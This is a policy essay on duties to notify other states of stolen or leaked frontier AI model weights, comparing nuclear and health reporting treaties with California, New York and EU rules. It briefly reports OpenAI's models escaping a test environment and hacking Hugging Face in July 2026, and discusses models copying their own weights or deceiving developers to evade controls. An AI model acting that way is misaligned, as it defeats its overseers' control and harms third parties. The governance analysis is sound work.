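# Telling other states when frontier AI model weights are stolen or leaked: lessons from nuclear and health reporting rules

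## What a weight breach is and why other states would want to know

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and uses to turn inputs into outputs. Companies that keep a model closed, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models, let customers send it requests but store the weights on computers that outsiders cannot access. A weight breach occurs when someone, or the model itself, takes, copies or publishes such weights without authorization.

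No known treaty obliges a government to tell other governments about a weight breach at a company on its territory. Under such a treaty, the state with jurisdiction over the company would have to give notice, and would be called the notifying state. A concerned state would be any state that the breach could harm or that could help limit the harm. How useful a notice is to a concerned state depends on what someone can do with the copied weights and how much of that a government can still prevent.

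### What the holder of a copy can do

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to make frontier developers seek government approval, describes the weights as a single computer file and treats access to it as equivalent to having trained the model oneself, without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, are more cautious. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes them as saying that in some cases, though not all, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the training cost. Their caution is sensible, because a frontier model needs a large bank of specialised chips to run at a useful speed, and software to spread the work across them. An intelligence service or a big technology company has both, but a lone hacker would have to rent the chips, which leaves traces with a cloud provider.

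Stolen model weights cannot be recalled once they have been copied. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, makes the same point about models that companies publish on purpose. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved the file elsewhere keeps it. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice the theft. Police can end the danger from stolen plutonium by recovering all of it, but after seizing a thief's computers they cannot know whether other copies of the model remain.

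A stolen model can also lose its safeguards. Filters on requests and answers, monitoring of users and the power to close accounts all stay on the developer's servers. The model's training to refuse certain requests is stored in the weights, but Bengio and colleagues report that a holder can undo it by training the model further on harmful examples. Developers can block this kind of tampering about ten times more effectively by filtering dangerous material out of the training data than by adding defences afterwards, though the model may lose some useful abilities too. Two stolen models of similar general ability can therefore become very different in how dangerous they are.

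A thief can also use stolen weights to work out how to attack the original model. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers can use openly published weights to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, and such flaws are harder to find from outside. Stolen weights are an even closer match, since the company may still be selling the same model. Every ministry, bank or hospital abroad that relies on the model therefore has an interest in the breach.

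Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so anyone may soon be able to download much of what a thief gains today. This somewhat weakens the case for telling other states about a breach. But defenders need those same months to repair their systems, so they need to be told quickly, and a slow notice is nearly worthless to them.

### Theft, leak, escape and distillation

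A theft puts the weights in the hands of a particular taker, while a leak makes them available to anyone, as happened to Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and to a Mistral model nicknamed Miqu in 2024. Other states can find a leaked file themselves on public sites, and a notice adds confirmation that it is genuine and some account of what the model can do. After a theft there may be no public sign, and a government that gets no notice must rely on its spies. The thief may also sell the file, or turn the theft into a leak by posting it.

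A weight breach could in principle happen without a human thief, if a model copied its own weights to a computer outside the company's control. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI was investigating how its AI systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company. An AI agent can do this by sending commands over the internet while its weights stay on the company's servers. Such an event is easy to confuse with a weight breach but is less serious, because the company can still switch the agent off, which it cannot do once a copy of the weights is running somewhere else.

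Distillation, the subject of an advisory in September 2026, means training a new model on an existing model's answers. A rival collects these answers by sending the model a great many requests, sometimes through accounts that break the company's terms of use, and its new model can gain much of the original's skill. Distillation is not a weight breach, because no file leaves the company and the rival trains its own, different weights. The loss also builds up over many requests that each look ordinary, so there is often no moment from which to count a deadline for notice. If a duty to notify covered distillation, governments would soon be sending each other notices about commercial disputes.

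The definition of a weight breach is harder to apply when attackers copy a model from outside. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) separates theft of the weights from attacks that extract or replicate a model this way. Attackers may use the model's query interface, the raw scores it gives to possible next words, or side channels, which are physical traces such as timing or power use. Some of these attacks produce only an imitation. If one recovers the actual weights, and the developer meant to keep them closed, the reporting duty should apply. A drafter can cover these cases by defining a breach by what the attacker obtains, regardless of the method.

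### How likely a theft is

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft. Their finding does not cover leaks, such as those of LLaMA and Miqu. It is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the public would not find out about a theft by a competent spy service.

One case since then has come close. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, discovered on 6 October 2026 that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. Its first statement reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets, according to 林 (2026) in *警惕AI資安風險*. On 9 November the company announced that the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack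 in Weeks* (2026). 林 specifies that the affected material included incomplete model weights. Investigators blamed a well-known criminal group with financial motives, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

Customers' unfinished models are a long way from a frontier system, and access does not prove that the intruders took usable copies. The incident still matters for anyone designing a duty to notify, because almost five weeks passed between the discovery and the news about the models, and the first account was wrong on the point a foreign government would most want to know. The weights were also held by a contractor rather than the firms building the models.

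Intruders have broken into frontier developers. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) described how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Someone who breaks into a company may still be unable to steal its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, rates how well a developer protects its weights by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

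| Security level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state cyber services |
| 5 | The same services' top-priority operations |

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was fully at level 3, and that level 3 was well below what a defence against China requires.

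Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair complaint about the exact rating, which also rests on unnamed sources, but it does little to weaken the main point, which Anthropic had already conceded. Faisal notes that in an August 2026 risk report, the company said its safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no frontier developer met that standard.

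Some security improvements could come quickly, but Bengio and colleagues expect that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. Until then, companies will be least able to keep out the thieves who are best able to run a frontier model.

### What a warned government could do

A government that knew of a breach could take several steps that an unwarned one would have no reason to take.

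- It could ask for access to the legitimate model and run it against its own networks, so as to find and repair the flaws that a thief would find with the stolen copy.
- It could alert the ministries, banks and hospitals that use the model, which might then limit what the model does without human supervision until the company has strengthened it.
- AI companies on its territory could search their logs for the same intruder. A method that worked against one developer may already be in use against another.
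- Hosting platforms could watch for the file, and cloud providers for unusual rentals of chips. These are measures of containment, a term for steps after a breach that limit copying, hosting and harmful use of the weights.
- If the model can help with biological weapons, the government could tighten the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which Bengio and colleagues list among the measures that make societies more resilient to AI.
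- Police could secure server and payment records before companies delete them in the ordinary course of business.
- It could interpret later attacks correctly. After the hack of July 2026, OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell the victim, Hugging Face, that OpenAI's models were behind it, according to James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Two rival governments left guessing for that long about the source of an AI-run attack might blame each other.

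The value of each step depends on who has the file. After a leak, hosting platforms can keep it from many casual users if they act quickly. Containment does almost nothing against a foreign intelligence service that runs the model in its own data centre. In that case, the useful steps are repairing networks and alerting the model's users. Sending a notice also carries a risk, because every recipient learns that a valuable file has been stolen or leaked, and some may look for it.

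### What states have promised so far

The nearest thing to an existing commitment is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a political declaration that governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. In the text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories say they are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. On specifics, however, they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents, including between governments, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The theft of a frontier model's weights would surely count as a serious cyber incident, but the text does not mention stolen weights, set a deadline or define which breaches must be reported.

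The list of signatories is a larger weakness. The Dutch government's version has nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Neither version includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies in the December security reviews, endorsed incident sharing by signing, but the US government, which would have to send the notice, has not endorsed it.

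Two broader proposals followed within the month. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Britain had already signalled that it would take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027 (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l’IA*, 2026). On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office named this plan the Manchester Compact and included the disclosure of risks and incidents among its subjects (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A government could propose a duty to notify other states of weight breaches under that heading.

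The most detailed draft agreement on AI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), addresses the development of AI far beyond human ability rather than the theft of weights. The paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt such development, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the computing power used in training. The training article of a related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, requires states to report runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 arithmetic operations to a new international agency before they begin, and to report and halt any larger run they discover. That article contains no duty to report stolen weights, but it lets the agency demand copies of models in training. The agency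 would then hold weights that someone could steal, so a breach duty added to the draft would have to bind the agency as well as the states.

Nuclear and health law provide closer models. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM), as amended in 2005, requires a state that learns of a theft of nuclear material to take steps to inform, as soon as possible, the other states it considers concerned. The Early Notification Convention, adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to report a nuclear accident when the radioactive release could affect safety in another country. Under the International Health Regulations (IHR), last amended in 2024, a state assesses a health event against a fixed set of questions and, if the answers point to a possible international emergency, notifies the World Health Organization within 24 hours.

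## Getting the news from the company to its government

After model weights are stolen or leaked, a government will usually depend on the company for the facts, because the logs that show who copied what are on the company's computers. A duty to tell other states therefore needs a domestic law that requires the company to report the breach to its government.

Three sets of rules come closest to such a law. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

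Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Act's rules for these models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The table compares the requirements on model weights in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Exfiltration means moving the weights out of the place where the developer keeps them.

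| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of weights | Same as SB 53 | Access to or transfer of weights from secure storage, by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself |
| Harm needed first? | Yes: death or bodily injury | Yes: death or bodily injury | No |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that the incident occurred | 5 days from awareness |
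| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Onward sharing | State bodies and the US federal government | "Other governmental entities" | Governed by the AI Act |

Both American laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, however capable a smaller model may be. The California column gives SB 53 as enacted in September 2025. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August 2026 to strengthen it, so anyone relying on the text should check for later amendments.

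### Whether someone must be hurt first

The main criticism of SB 53 as a breach rule is that a developer need not report stolen weights until the theft has injured or killed someone. The text supports this criticism, because the duty to report covers only "critical safety incidents", and a weight breach counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

The 24-hour deadline does not fill the gap. It applies when a developer finds that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not a critical safety incident, so on a plain reading it would not trigger the deadline even if the danger were obvious.

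Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March that intruders have copied its best model. The EU Code would require a first report by 6 March, but the California and New York laws would not yet require one. In June the thieves use the model to attack a hospital and a patient dies, and in August investigators trace the attack to the stolen copy. The developer's duty to report under the state laws begins only then, with a deadline of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. If nobody made the connection, neither state would ever require a report.

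California's lawmakers considered a wider rule and then narrowed it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the July 2025 version of the bill covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any modification or exfiltration of them, with no mention of harm. Lawmakers also narrowed the clause on loss of control, which had originally included damage to property.

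New York's bill, as passed in June 2025, covered the theft, inadvertent release or escape of model weights, among other events, if there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" (quoted in Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). The March 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's wording.

There is a reasonable case for limiting which incidents companies must report. "Unauthorized access" could include an engineer opening a folder without the right permission, and an office that received hundreds of such reports might miss a serious one. But a rule can exclude trivial events without requiring that someone be injured first. New York's earlier test did this by considering whether risk had increased, though a developer that did not know who had the file might have struggled to show that it had. A simpler rule would require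 a report whenever someone outside the company may have obtained a usable copy.

SB 53 requires a developer to report when a model deceives the developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one has been hurt. This could cover some cases in which a model copies its own weights, but not ordinary theft by people.

SB 53 also protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks and lets members of the public report incidents, so an engineer could warn the state about a theft that the company had no duty to report. Cooley notes that New York's amendments removed the equivalent protection for employees.

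### How firm the European rule is

The EU Code is much closer to what an interstate duty needs. A developer must report on reasonable suspicion, and if it lacks some of the facts, it records the gaps and reports anyway. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The American laws allow but do not require a developer to amend its first report.

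A company could argue that the Code does not require it to report stolen weights unless the theft has caused one of the harms listed in the AI Act. The Code's deadlines apply to "serious incidents", and its glossary gives priority to any definition in Article 3 of the Act. That article defines a serious incident by results such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not list stolen weights. The better reading is that the drafters meant to include theft, since they named exfiltration and gave it a deadline. But Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations in force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions that the Code leaves unanswered.

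An accidental leak may fall outside the Code's definition too. Exfiltration must be carried out by an unauthorised actor or by the model itself, and an employee who has permission to handle the weights but uploads them to a public site by mistake is arguably not an unauthorised actor. New York's earlier phrase, "inadvertent release", covered this case.

Since the Code is voluntary, a developer may choose another way to comply with the AI Act. The Act would still require it to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the five-day limit and the explicit reference to weights appear only in the Code.

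### Who may tell a foreign government

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general send reports to the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government. Foreign governments are not on the list. Before sending a report, the officials must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security. They do not have to send it to the federal government, which is the only government that could give notice under a treaty. The state's annual summaries, due from 2027, will be anonymous and aggregated, so they will be of no use as a warning.

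New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities". The Act does not define the phrase, which is broad enough to include a foreign ministry. A state financial regulator is unlikely to write to foreign governments about espionage, because foreign affairs are a federal matter. It would more likely pass the report to federal officials and let them decide whether to tell other governments.

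In Europe, Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. This is a usable legal basis for warning other states, but someone has to negotiate the arrangements before a breach. The Act also refers to regulators, while the offices that most need the warning may be cyber defence agencies.

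An American developer that follows the Code might have to tell European authorities within five days about a theft that it need not report to any American office under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Those authorities could then know about the breach before the US government, which is supposed to notify them.

The American laws may not last, either. As of March 2026, according to Cooley, Congress had passed no frontier AI law and the White House was urging it to override state AI laws. If Congress overrode them without adding a federal reporting duty, the federal government would lose even the limited reports that the states might forward. The state laws offer an easy route to a national system, because both let a developer comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter.

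### The case for 24 hours

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stricter rule. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, a developer would write a "national security case". This document would argue, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable danger, for example because it cannot help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in the document would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it.

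Ortega's main reasons are that the agency needs to know quickly, because it may have to coordinate an emergency response, and that the proposal copies existing American practice in nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. Ortega argues that these fields' reporting systems are good templates for frontier AI because the worst accidents in all four fields could kill thousands of people within months.

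The need for containment is a stronger reason for a 24-hour deadline than similar death tolls are. Fields with similar death tolls may need different deadlines, because a nuclear operator can see that a reactor is damaged, while an AI company may spend days working out whether an intruder reached the weights. A 24-hour limit can still work if companies are allowed to send a short, uncertain first report.

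The definition of an incident is more useful here than the deadline, because it doesn't require that anyone has been hurt. Suppose a developer argues that its model is safe because filters and account bans stop users from getting help with a biological weapon. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those protections, so the theft undermines the argument and the developer must report it. If the developer instead argues that the model is too weak to help anyone, the theft may change little and no report is due. The reporting duty would therefore increase with the danger of the model.

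The approach has two weaknesses when applied to weight breaches. It relies on the developer's own document, so a company could reduce its reporting by making fewer claims. Ortega also limits the plan to publicly released systems, while accepting that developers could write similar cases for internal models. A spy service may well prefer to steal an unreleased model, which is often the company's strongest.

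### How the news travelled in July 2026

The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, though not a weight breach, shows how slowly two companies can piece together one incident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems, and OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials.

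Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected an attack by an AI agent, but it did not know which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the agent was its own, as *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) recorded at the time. The disclosure came five days after Hugging Face's announcement and 17 days after the outage.

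OpenAI says the delay occurred because it did not know. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI has the most to explain, but its account is plausible because each firm held evidence that the other lacked.

A deadline that runs from a developer's discovery would not have started until that exchange. The same could happen after a theft if the first sign is an attack on somebody else, perhaps abroad. A reporting system therefore has to carry news to developers as well as from them, so that a victim or a foreign government can ask developers whether a model is one of theirs. The notice of 16 July was incomplete but still useful, because it described the kind of intruder other companies should look for.

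SB 53 did not cover the incident. Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). Companies will learn from the lawsuit that admitting fault is risky. Both state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but they also allow the reports to reach the attorney general, who can sue. A company that fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to delay concluding that it has discovered an incident.

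### Outside the United States and the European Union

Few other governments could count on a report. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of places, including the EU, that matter as markets or regulators but host no frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law. Duties to report serious incidents mostly used channels built for other purposes, and fell on the businesses that use AI rather than those that build the models.

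Weights can be stolen or leaked in a country that has no frontier developer. A developer may rent a data centre abroad or give a copy to a foreign contractor, and the breach at Fireworks AI showed that a hosting company can lose its customers' models. Some of these countries also have developers just behind the frontier. Schwab and colleagues treat France and Canada as borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models that fall below California's computing threshold.

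Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found a similar result for 24 countries, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Sharing risk information across borders was another of the clearest gaps. Public information may miss secret arrangements between security services, but companies cannot follow reporting procedures they do not know about.

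### What domestic law has to contain

The law should require a company to report when it has reason to believe that someone may have obtained model weights without authorization, whether or not harm has followed. This should include cases where weights are published by accident or copied by the model itself. Covering only models above a training computation threshold would leave out smaller models with dangerous abilities, so the government also needs the power to add models by name or by capability.

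Everyone who holds the weights should have to report a theft or leak, including cloud providers, contractors and outside testers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place this duty on the developer that trained the model. If a hosting company is slow to tell the developer about an incident, the developer's reporting deadline starts late.

The company's deadline for reporting to its government has to be short enough that the government can still meet its own deadline for telling other states. A government could not keep a promise to notify its partners within a day of a breach if its law gave the company 15 days to report. The first report should require only the basic facts and a frank account of what is unknown. Later corrections should be compulsory, because a first account can be wrong, as Fireworks AI's was.

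Developers should report to one national office that can reach foreign governments at any hour. If they report to a state office instead, that office should have to forward the report to the national one at once. The RAISE Act already makes large developers name a first, second and third contact person for official enquiries. A national law could copy this so that the national office can also pass warnings from abroad to developers.

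The law should let the government office that receives a company's report send the necessary facts to foreign governments without the company's consent. It should also specify how the office will protect trade secrets and details that could help another thief. If officials have to settle these questions during a breach, they will probably wait for legal advice.

A company should face a serious penalty for hiding a breach, but courts should not be able to treat a prompt report as an admission of fault. The company would remain liable for poor security proved by other evidence. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act caps them at $3 million for repeat violations. Both sums are small for a large developer, which the laws define as one with annual revenue above $500 million. Employees who report a breach also need protection, because they may be the only people outside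 management who know about it.

A company that keeps poor logs can miss a theft or leak and truthfully say it has nothing to report. The law should therefore require developers and hosts to record access to weights, watch for unusually large transfers and keep the records long enough for investigators to use them.

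## Wording the basic duty: the rule on stolen nuclear material

A government that learns of a weight breach from a company needs a rule on when to tell other states. Article 5(2)(a) of the CPPNM is the closest model because it covers theft rather than accidents or disease. Under the amended text in the Centre for International Law's *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005), a state must, "as soon as possible", take "appropriate steps" to warn any other states "which appear to it to be concerned". The duty covers any theft, robbery or other unlawful taking of nuclear material, or a "credible threat" of one. "Where appropriate", the state must also inform the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons.

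The clause dates from the original convention. The 1979 version, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CPPNM and Amendment*, differs mainly in mentioning "international organizations" without naming the IAEA. Governments left little record of what they meant by the vaguer words. According to a Commonwealth commentary on the website of UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, the published negotiating papers give no clear guide to interpreting the 1979 text. The conference record in the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2006) shows that when delegates met to amend the treaty in July 2005, their main committee sent Article 5 to the drafters without comment.

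### What the wording leaves to the notifying state

"Appropriate steps" lets the state choose how to inform others and how much to tell them. It could telephone, send a diplomatic note or use its intelligence service. Article 5 does not specify what the message must contain, so a state that mentioned only "a security incident" could argue that it had complied.

"As soon as possible" sets no starting point and no deadline. A government could count from the first alarm or from the end of its investigation, and it could argue that a slow legal review made earlier notice impossible.

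The words "which appear to it to be concerned" let the notifying state decide which other states to tell. It must act in good faith, as with any treaty, but a state that wasn't told would struggle to prove that it should have appeared concerned. After a nuclear theft, geography narrows the choice to neighbours and countries on likely smuggling routes. Stolen model weights can reach any country within hours, so a government could defend telling almost any group of states, even just its two closest allies. The clause's reference to other states, rather than other parties to the treaty, is worth copying because it allows a warning to go to a country that never joined but relies on the stolen model or hosts the thief's server.

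"Credible threat" could mean a threat that somebody makes or a danger that officials discover. Under the second meaning, frontier weights are always under credible threat, since the December 2026 security reviews found both OpenAI and Anthropic vulnerable to state hackers. A government cannot keep sending the same warning every day and would probably send none, so a rule for weights has to refer to a particular plot or intruder.

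The phrase "where appropriate" means the IAEA may never hear of a theft. No AI body has the IAEA's role, so anyone copying the phrase would first have to find or create a body to notify.

Article 5(2) opens by requiring states to assist, "in accordance with their national law", any state that requests help in recovering and protecting material. It then gives the duty to inform as an example of that assistance, so a lawyer could also argue that notice is due only on request. That reading makes little sense, because a state cannot ask about a theft it has not heard of, but a new treaty could avoid the argument by giving notice its own article. Article 6 also lets a state withhold information if its law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would endanger the state's security.

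Loose wording makes a treaty easier to join. The conference adopted the 2005 amendment by consensus, and delegates of 82 states signed its Final Act. Some of those governments might have refused a rule that specified whom to call and by when. But loose wording would do more harm in a rule on model weights than in one on nuclear material, because a vague or late notice leaves other states little time to repair their systems.

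Under Article 5(1), each state must also identify a point of contact and make it known to the others, directly or through the IAEA. The 1979 text, reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), went further by requiring states to name a central authority and point of contact responsible for protecting nuclear material and coordinating recovery and response. The older version suits model weights better because the office that receives a warning should have the power to act on it.

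### Warning another state of a planned theft

Article 5(3) deals with sabotage and covers a case that Article 5(2)(a) leaves unclear. A state that knows of a credible threat of sabotage in another state "shall decide on appropriate steps" to inform that state as soon as possible. The recipient is fixed, so there is no argument about which state is concerned. But a duty to decide on steps is weaker than a duty to take them, and a government might decide to wait.

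For theft, Article 5(2)(a) does not specify where the material or the threat must be. On a plain reading, it binds a state that discovers a plot to steal plutonium in another country. A reluctant government could argue that the drafters mentioned threats in another state only for sabotage, so only the state where a theft happens must give notice of it. A rule on weights should state expressly whether a state must report thefts and threats of theft abroad.

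There is a strong case for requiring a state to warn another state of a planned theft of model weights. A warning that stops the copying is more useful than any notice sent afterwards, because nobody can reliably get a copy back once it is made. A foreign intelligence service watching a criminal group may also learn of the plan before the targeted company does.

Intelligence services will object that a warning could reveal how they learned of the theft. They could often avoid this by limiting the warning to specific advice, such as to close a particular account or fix a particular software flaw. That may be enough to stop the theft without identifying the thief or explaining how the service knows.

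The harder problem is that a government may be content to see a rival's best model stolen, and may hope to obtain a copy. If its own spies are planning the theft, no wording will make it give a warning. The duty would therefore work mainly between friendly states, and between rivals when the thief is a criminal group that both have reason to fear. Those cases are still enough to justify including the duty, worded as "shall inform that State" rather than "shall decide on appropriate steps".

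### Models in military or intelligence use

Article 2(5) excludes nuclear material "used or retained for military purposes" from the convention, along with any nuclear facility containing it. If thieves took plutonium from a weapons store, the CPPNM would not require the state to tell anyone. In the preamble, the parties state their understanding that states possessing military material protect it stringently and will continue to do so.

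A matching exclusion would leave a much larger gap in a treaty on weights. A kilogram of plutonium is in one place at a time, and a state can assign it to a military or a civilian stock. A company can supply the same model to banks, hospitals and a defence ministry, and every copy of the weights is identical. If the exclusion applied to the model, one defence contract could remove it from the treaty's coverage. If it applied only to the ministry's copy, a thief could get the civilian model by stealing that copy, and the state would not have to report the theft. The wording on facilities could exclude a whole commercial data centre because one customer was an army.

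Governments also could not honestly repeat the preamble's assurance about stringent protection while frontier developers cannot keep out the best state attackers. Selling a model to a military does not make the company's own copy of the weights any safer.

Governments will still want some exclusion, because a notice could reveal which models their armed forces and spies use. A narrower exclusion would cover only weights that a government or its contractor developed from scratch for military or intelligence purposes. States should still report the theft of a commercial model that an army has adapted, because the thief also gets most of the original model's abilities. The notice could leave out where the theft happened and what the army used the model for.

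Even the narrow version leaves a serious gap, because the owner of a model built solely for cyberattacks would have no duty to warn anyone of its loss, and such a model could be among the most dangerous to lose. Major military powers may refuse to join on any other terms, so the choice may be between accepting this gap and having a treaty without them.

A different clause, Article 2(4)(b), excludes the official activities of a state's military forces to the extent that other rules of international law govern them. Before the 2005 conference, Mexico objected that the clause would create loopholes, according to the record published by the IAEA. Mexico gave the example of a soldier who sabotages a nuclear plant, and said other states could not request the soldier's extradition under the amended convention. The clause would be a poor fit for weights, because some of the hackers best able to steal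 them work for armed forces. If a foreign military unit stole weights, the victim's government might argue that the treaty did not cover the theft and so did not require the government to notify anyone.

### The voluntary database that grew beside the treaty

States also share information about missing nuclear material through the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, which the agency set up in 1995 after the first documented cases of nuclear smuggling. Participation is voluntary and creates no duty to report, according to the IAEA's *Guidelines for the ITDB States' Points of Contact* (2023). The database at first covered illicit trafficking, and since 2000 it has also covered losses, unauthorised disposal, failed attempts and the discovery of uncontrolled material. The IAEA also encourages states to report scams in which a seller passes off harmless material as radioactive.

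The database held 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, reported by 145 states, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 14 per cent involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium. Most of the rest involved other radioactive material, much of it from industrial or medical equipment.

| Link to trafficking or malicious use | Share of incidents, 1993–2025 |
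|---|---|
| Likely | Nearly 8% (359 incidents) |
| Undetermined | 24% |
| Unlikely | 68% |

Reports rose from 147 in 2024 (IAEA, 2025) to 236 in 2025. The IAEA said the increase came mainly from retrospective reporting (quoted in Pashby, 2026, *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015*). Only 34 states reported anything in 2025. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, but the figures do not distinguish them from states that had incidents and did not report them.

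The system's main weakness as a model for weights is slow reporting. Its terms encourage states to report within 24 hours if possible, but the IAEA admits that they rarely do and says the database is not an alert system. The Home Office lists one British entry, the 2006 polonium poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko, under 2016. Pashby suggests this may be because the public inquiry published its report that year.

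A similar database for AI would be useful for finding patterns across many small events, such as failed intrusions or hackers' false claims to be selling a famous model, but it should not replace a duty to warn. The IAEA likewise holds that a state that reports an incident to its database must still meet its obligations under the CPPNM. The treaty does not create a register of Article 5 notices, so the database figures do not measure how well states comply with it.

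Two features of the database are worth copying in the duty itself. First, states can report a theft without knowing why someone took the material. They usually do not know; according to the factsheet that Pashby quotes, the intent behind 86.6 per cent of thefts remains undetermined. Second, the IAEA defines the database's subject as material "out of regulatory control", which describes the material's status rather than a criminal act. The same approach would cover weights that an employee publishes by accident or that a model copies by itself, since neither event is clearly an "unlawful taking".

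### Where the nuclear comparison fails

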